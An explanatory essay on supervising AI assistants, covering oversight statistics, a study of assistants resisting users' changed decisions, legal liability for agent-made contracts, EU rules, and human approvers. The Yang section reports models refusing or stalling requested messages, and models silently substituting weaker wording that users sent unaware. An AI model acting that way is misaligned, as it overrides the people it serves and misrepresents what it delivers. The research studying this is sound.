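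Many interruptions are not meant to catch errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If the 32% share is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to supply context or corrections rise from about 1.6% to 2.9% of turns, an increase of only 1.3 percentage points, while automatic approval doubles.

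Other evidence is mixed. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions can accompany better results. But among customers who build on Anthropic's models directly, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is probably true, but it also means that people monitor work less closely when it is harder to follow.

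The trends may also have more mundane explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may come from people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more input. And the people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those for whom the agent worked well.

The data show that people supervise differently as they gain experience, but not whether they supervise better. The more favourable reading, that they supervise better, is most plausible for programming, where the data come from. Anthropic says that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review it before release. Half of all turns also last less than about 45 seconds, so the person who interrupts has usually not been away for long. Someone who lets an assistant answer her letters can't test whether a reply offended her landlord.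 For decisions like that, rising automatic approval looks more like weaker supervision until somebody measures how many errors people catch.

### Changing direction halfway

A person who takes over a task may want to stop it or continue it towards a different goal. An assistant that has spent weeks helping with the old plan can make the change of goal harder. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied this problem in both models and people.

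The experiment with people had 360 US participants. Each invested 10,000 dollars in a fictional start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. Then the lead investor withdrew 6,000 dollars. All participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Participants were randomly assigned to one of six scripted versions of the assistant's replies.

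| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Reopened the decision without citing the history | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing the history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
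| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

In the last version, the full text of the letter was on the screen, but nothing marked it as different from the request. Participants could send it, ask for changes or hold it. They rated this assistant about as low for questioning their decision as the one that simply obeyed (2.57 and 2.52 on a seven-point scale). Counting finished tasks would also have shown little difference between the two assistants, since 86.7% and 88.3% of people sent a letter.

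Of the 45 people who sent the suspension, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend and only 11 said they still wanted to cancel, so we can't conclude that the assistant tricked three-quarters of people. Even when the assistant obeyed, 43.3% ended up preferring suspension, so many people's decision to withdraw was never firm. Yang asked about their intention only after they had acted, so we can't tell whether people overlooked the change, accepted it or talked themselves into it later. The study also used only one invented scenario, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves.

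The scripts resemble what real models do. Yang had six models talk an executive through the consequences of removing a senior employee, and then had the executive ask for a message that contradicted the position they had reached. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4, and usually asked the user to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote every message. With the conversation, the six models wrote 197 messages, and 71 of these contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies and softer wording.

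In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided that email. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one saying only that the plan to go public was paused. GPT-5.4, from the family that had been most obedient earlier, wrote this weaker version in 13 of 15 runs. The executive in the first scenario gave no reason for changing course, and Yang suggests that models might behave differently if users gave one.

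Yang recommends that a permissible current instruction should prevail over what the assistant has inferred from the past, and that the assistant should disclose any material departure outside the document and get approval for it. That seems right, and it is compatible with Schrage's preference for the morning's rule over the midnight instruction, because the user set that rule and the assistant did not infer it. In one user report Yang collected, a programmer had told an assistant never to write complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. This differs from the case of the suspension letter, which nobody had authorised, because the programmer had authorised the refusal himself.

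Asking first also has a drawback, since only 60.7% of people sent a letter when the assistant offered its view. For ordinary changes of plan, a plain label above the draft would interrupt less, such as "You asked to cancel. This letter cancels the investment and asks for the full amount back." If the label doesn't match the letter, she has a fair chance of noticing. A different model should write the label from the finished letter alone, because the model that softened the letter might soften the label too.

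### Practice takeovers

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. In the meta-analysis of driving, people who had already taken over once in an experiment were faster the next time, which gives this suggestion some support. But the benefit may be short-lived, and some of it may come from getting used to the simulator. The improvement is also in speed, which matters less than understanding in an office.

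Endsley and Kiris found that people who stayed involved in the decisions understood the situation better when the system failed. This finding and those on lost skills are reasons for users to keep doing part of the work themselves, but neither shows how much is enough. A fixed share can also give very little practice when the task is rare. A traveller who has six cancelled flights a year and handles one in ten herself gets to practise once every 20 months.

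She could instead choose which decisions to make herself based on what she would need to do in an emergency. If her assistant handles all her supplier payments, she might make one herself each month so that she still knows the bank's limits and which supplier changes its account details. She could also take over a task halfway through, without planning to, and finish it using only the handover note. She could then record how long she needed before her first correct step and what was missing from the note. A low-stakes task is best for this, such as a restaurant booking for a date that can move.

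The user also needs to practise using the stop control, preferably from a phone and away from home. This takes a couple of minutes and may reveal that she has forgotten the password to the page with the stop button.

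## Who answers for a delegated decision

Some mistakes create legal obligations before anyone can stop the assistant. Suppose a tenant asks her assistant to arrange broadband for a new flat. Her mandate allows only a plan that costs at most 35 euros a month and that she can cancel in any month. The assistant misreads an offer and accepts a 24-month contract at 60 euros a month, or 1,440 euros in all. She finds the confirmation three weeks later.

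A weekly look at new commitments would have saved her most of that money. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most contracts made online within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for service they have already used. The UK has a similar rule. (If the seller never told her about this right, she has up to a year longer. It isn't clear whether telling her assistant counts as telling her.)

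### Does the contract bind her?

It probably does. The main US law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer. Under the Massachusetts version of its key rule, the General Court's *Section 14*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The law treats such a program as its user's tool. The intention that a contract requires comes from her decision to set up and use the program.

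The Act lets individuals cancel some mistaken transactions, but only when they made the error themselves. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated site can cancel if the site gave her no chance to correct the number. She must also report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. If her assistant makes the error, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually harder to use.

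The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a similar approach. It is a template from the UN's commission on international trade law and has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated system's action is attributed. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide lists facts that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

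Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the seller can't rely on the assistant's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The tenant would probably fail this test, because plenty of people choose a 24-month plan at 60 euros. She would have a much better case if a misplaced decimal point had made the price 6,000 euros a month, or if the seller had hidden text on its page to trick AI agents.

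Keeping the 35-euro limit in her mandate secret helped her assistant bargain, but it also meant the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the seller's system had received the limit and accepted 60 euros anyway, she could argue that the seller knew about the mistake.

When software acts on both sides of a deal, someone must decide whose knowledge counts. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left the question to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software had known, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held the trades valid.

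Few disputes about consumers' own agents seem to have led to rulings yet. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the UK government's website, notes that most consumer AI has so far supported decisions and left the action to the user, which is likely one reason for the lack of rulings. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). Those rules are proposals from a research body, and the 2026 terms cover only dealings between businesses.

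### Who pays

The tenant may owe the seller 1,440 euros and still have a claim against the company that provides her assistant. UNCITRAL states that attributing an act to the user doesn't settle who finally bears the loss or affect any claim against the provider. Her claim depends on the provider's terms, consumer law and what she can prove. A written limit of 35 euros and a record of what the assistant accepted would be good evidence, while an instruction to "find me a decent deal" would leave much more open to dispute.

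The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own software. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, read in an answer from Air Canada's chatbot that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Air Canada refused to refund part of the fare.

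Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded the customer 650.88 dollars, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare of 979.48 dollars. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

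This small-claims decision from British Columbia doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada relied on contract terms it didn't submit, so a better-prepared company might do better. Moffatt had read a false statement from the seller's software, whereas the tenant's own assistant made the mistake. The idea that software is not a separate person helped Moffatt, but it works against the tenant when the seller demands payment.

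Still, how the loss is calculated shows what she would need to prove against her provider. If she would have kept a 35-euro plan for two years, she would have paid 840 euros, so the mistake cost her 600 euros. If she would have moved out after six months, she would have paid 210 euros, so the mistake cost her 1,230 euros. The right to cancel monthly is worth more than the lower price, but she would have to show that she was likely to use it.

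Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's competition and consumer regulator, a firm is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even when another company designed or supplies the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance is written for businesses, not for people with their own assistants, but a company that sells such an assistant to a customer is also a business. In one example, a service's agent looks for the cheapest deals. The results must match the customer's criteria, and the service must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers.

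In another CMA illustration, summarised by the law firm Ashurst, a personal shopping agent compares prices, negotiates and switches providers. The safeguards include the business accepting liability, the user confirming high-risk actions, and audit logs. These safeguards would suit the tenant well, but they only illustrate good practice and give her no right to a refund.

### Which duties reach a private assistant

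EU rules on explanation and human review mostly apply to organisations that make decisions about other people. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities. The AI Act has a similar exemption for people who use AI outside their work.

| Rule | Private errands | Organisations deciding about others |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Usually binds the user to what her assistant accepts | Usually binds the organisation |
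| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Put no duty on the user, but may apply to the provider | Apply to fully automated decisions with serious effects |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Puts no duty on the user | Applies to high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Puts no duty on the user | Applies to many decisions that rely on high-risk systems |

The exemptions cover only private activities. A landlord who lets an AI assistant reject applicants for a flat is running a business, however small, so the GDPR applies to him. A manager who uses her personal AI assistant to rate an employee is deciding on her employer's behalf, even if she pays for the subscription herself.

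### Who must explain

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation can make them only if they are necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises them, or she explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or her consent, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the decision's significance and expected consequences for her.

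In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what this information must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

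A company can't withhold information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

It is less clear whether the tenant could use these rights against her assistant's provider. The contract has legal effects on her, and software chose it using her data. But the provider could argue that she made the decision herself when she wrote the mandate, and that the software only carried it out. That argument is stronger if the software applied a fixed price rule than if a twin picked the contract it predicted she would want. It might still be worth writing to the provider, because the GDPR also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which could include the record of the purchase.

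Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision, including systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal and credit scoring. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers cases in which a human made the final decision with the software's help. It does not cover Daniel's declined meeting, because missing a conversation about prices is not significant enough.

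### Who can demand a human

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation, but not to have anyone reconsider the decision. They need Article 22 of the GDPR, another law or the organisation's own rules for that.

Adding a person who signs off doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A manager who accepts nearly every rating from her software could face a similar argument. (The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on it should check the current wording.)

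Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying too readily on the output, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The effect on Article 86 is less clear because it is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027. The GDPR rights already apply.

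### When a professional delegates

Professional duties stay with the person who holds the licence. A client can't sue a lawyer's AI assistant, and a patient can't ask a medical board to discipline a doctor's digital twin. If a twin drafts a treatment plan that no competent doctor would have approved, the doctor can't defend it by saying that the twin's decisions usually match their own. That argument may make the doctor's position worse, since the doctor let the twin decide without checking the plan.

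Disclosure rules are more varied. For US lawyers, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 ties disclosure to what the client has at stake. Lawyers need informed consent before they put a client's confidential information into some AI tools, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. They must also consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, and answer truthfully if the client asks whether they used one. Disclosure doesn't entitle a lawyer to let a twin accept a settlement, because that decision belongs to the client.

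Since January 2025, California has required medical practices to label messages about a patient's health that were written by generative AI, and to tell the patient how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. This exemption is sensible if the doctor really reads the message, but it's hard to call it a review when a doctor clears 60 drafts in ten minutes, or one every ten seconds.

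Managers in the EU already have to tell employees about fully automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Until then, a manager who edits an appraisal drafted by her twin may have no specific duty under the AI Act to disclose the twin's role, but she probably should. The employee will want to know whether to challenge her judgement or the records the twin used, and finding out later would damage trust in every earlier appraisal.

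### Who owns an employee's twin

The British firm Bloor Research has given digital twins to all 50 of its staff, according to the Croatian news site tportal, citing a 2026 BBC report. The first belongs to the analyst Richard Skellett, who built it from his meetings, calls, documents and presentations. Colleagues can consult it about work but can't open its sections on his family and private paperwork. One employee retired gradually while his twin took over part of his job. The firm used another employee's twin during her maternity leave instead of hiring a replacement.

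Skellett thinks people should own their twins and charge for their use. Josh Bersin, whose consulting company has also given its staff twins, argues that the employer usually owns the intellectual property. Each is right about part of the twin. Employers usually own the copyright in reports and emails that staff write for their jobs, and a departing analyst can't take a model containing clients' secrets to a competitor. But a twin also contains personal data about how someone thinks and writes, and an employee keeps her data protection rights when she leaves. In the EU, she can object to further use or ask for deletion, though the employer may have grounds to refuse. Her consent is a weak basis for building the twin, because people find it hard to refuse their employer.

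It therefore makes sense to agree on how the twin may be used instead of looking for one owner. A contract could let the firm keep the documents but require it, on the employee's last day, to stop the twin from making decisions or using her name. If both sides want the twin to answer colleagues' questions for another six months, they can agree on a fee, an end date and a label saying that she no longer works there. She can't correct it after she leaves, and its knowledge of clients will soon be out of date.

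Suppose an employee's digital twin promises a client a discount while she is on maternity leave. The firm chose to use the twin, controlled its access and got the benefit, which are among the facts UNCITRAL's guide uses to attribute an act. The firm should answer to the client, and it would be unfair to discipline the employee for the promise. The employment lawyer Jean-Pierre van Zyl expects such cases to shape the law, for example when an employee is punished for something a twin did.

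### Feeling less responsible

People's sense of responsibility doesn't follow these legal rules. Hüholt ran two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, who could make a real donation decision themselves or delegate it, some to an AI and others to another person. People were more willing to delegate to the AI. Those who delegated felt less responsible for the outcome, especially if they had delegated to an AI.

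When the decision had real consequences, participants also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's abilities to suit themselves. Hüholt argues that this helps people justify handing over a moral choice, since it's easier to pass on a difficult decision after concluding that the software is good at it. This fits the dice experiments of Köbis and colleagues, in which people cheated more when they gave a program vague instructions.

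Participants chose whether to delegate, so those who did may already have felt less responsible. That doesn't easily explain why the difference was larger with AI, unless the two options attracted different people. Donating is also a kind act, and someone whose assistant has just cost her 1,440 euros may feel differently. But if the pattern holds in ordinary use, people will check least carefully when they delegate to software, while the law continues to treat the software's acts as theirs.

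### The person who only approves

Many organisations respond to this problem by requiring a human to approve the software's decisions. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval, so that people keep authority over critical actions. It adds that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's legal responsibility. The CMA also wants a person "actively checking" an agent's decisions. On this view, the approver can catch errors that nobody foresaw, and someone with a complaint has a person to ask.

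Critics think the person who approves a decision often serves mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a personnel office employee who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuitable for some of the posts. Nobody has trained her to recognise those cases, her managers encourage her to use the software for everything, and she has no time to assess applicants herself. If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, the employee can answer honestly and still give a bad explanation, because she doesn't understand the software.

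Loi and Spielkamp define accountability as responsibility for a choice, a duty to give reasons to someone entitled to them, and exposure to some sanction. Blaming the employee provides the sanction but doesn't require the managers or the software company to explain anything. They think this is wrong in public administration even when the software decides well, because citizens are entitled to answers from those who govern them.

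Both sides could accept that some approvers are useful and others aren't, but they disagree about what to presume when nobody has checked. An organisation can test an approver by mixing 20 cases with known errors into her normal work. If she stops 17, she is a real safeguard. If she stops three, the organisation should give her more time, training or information, or stop counting her approval as a control. It should also check whether she can refuse cases without missing her targets. If she can't, the manager who set the targets should answer for what she lets through.

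Three out of 20 is still better than none, as defenders of approval can fairly argue, but only if the organisation doesn't relax its other checks because a human has signed.

Private users face the same problem with approval prompts. Suppose the tenant's assistant had asked "Accept offer 4471?" and she had tapped "Allow" on the bus. The seller and the provider would both have a stronger case, since they could say she had approved the contract. But the prompt didn't mention the 24 months or the 60 euros. To rely on her approval, a provider should have to produce the exact screen she saw, so it needs to record the text of each prompt as well as her answer.
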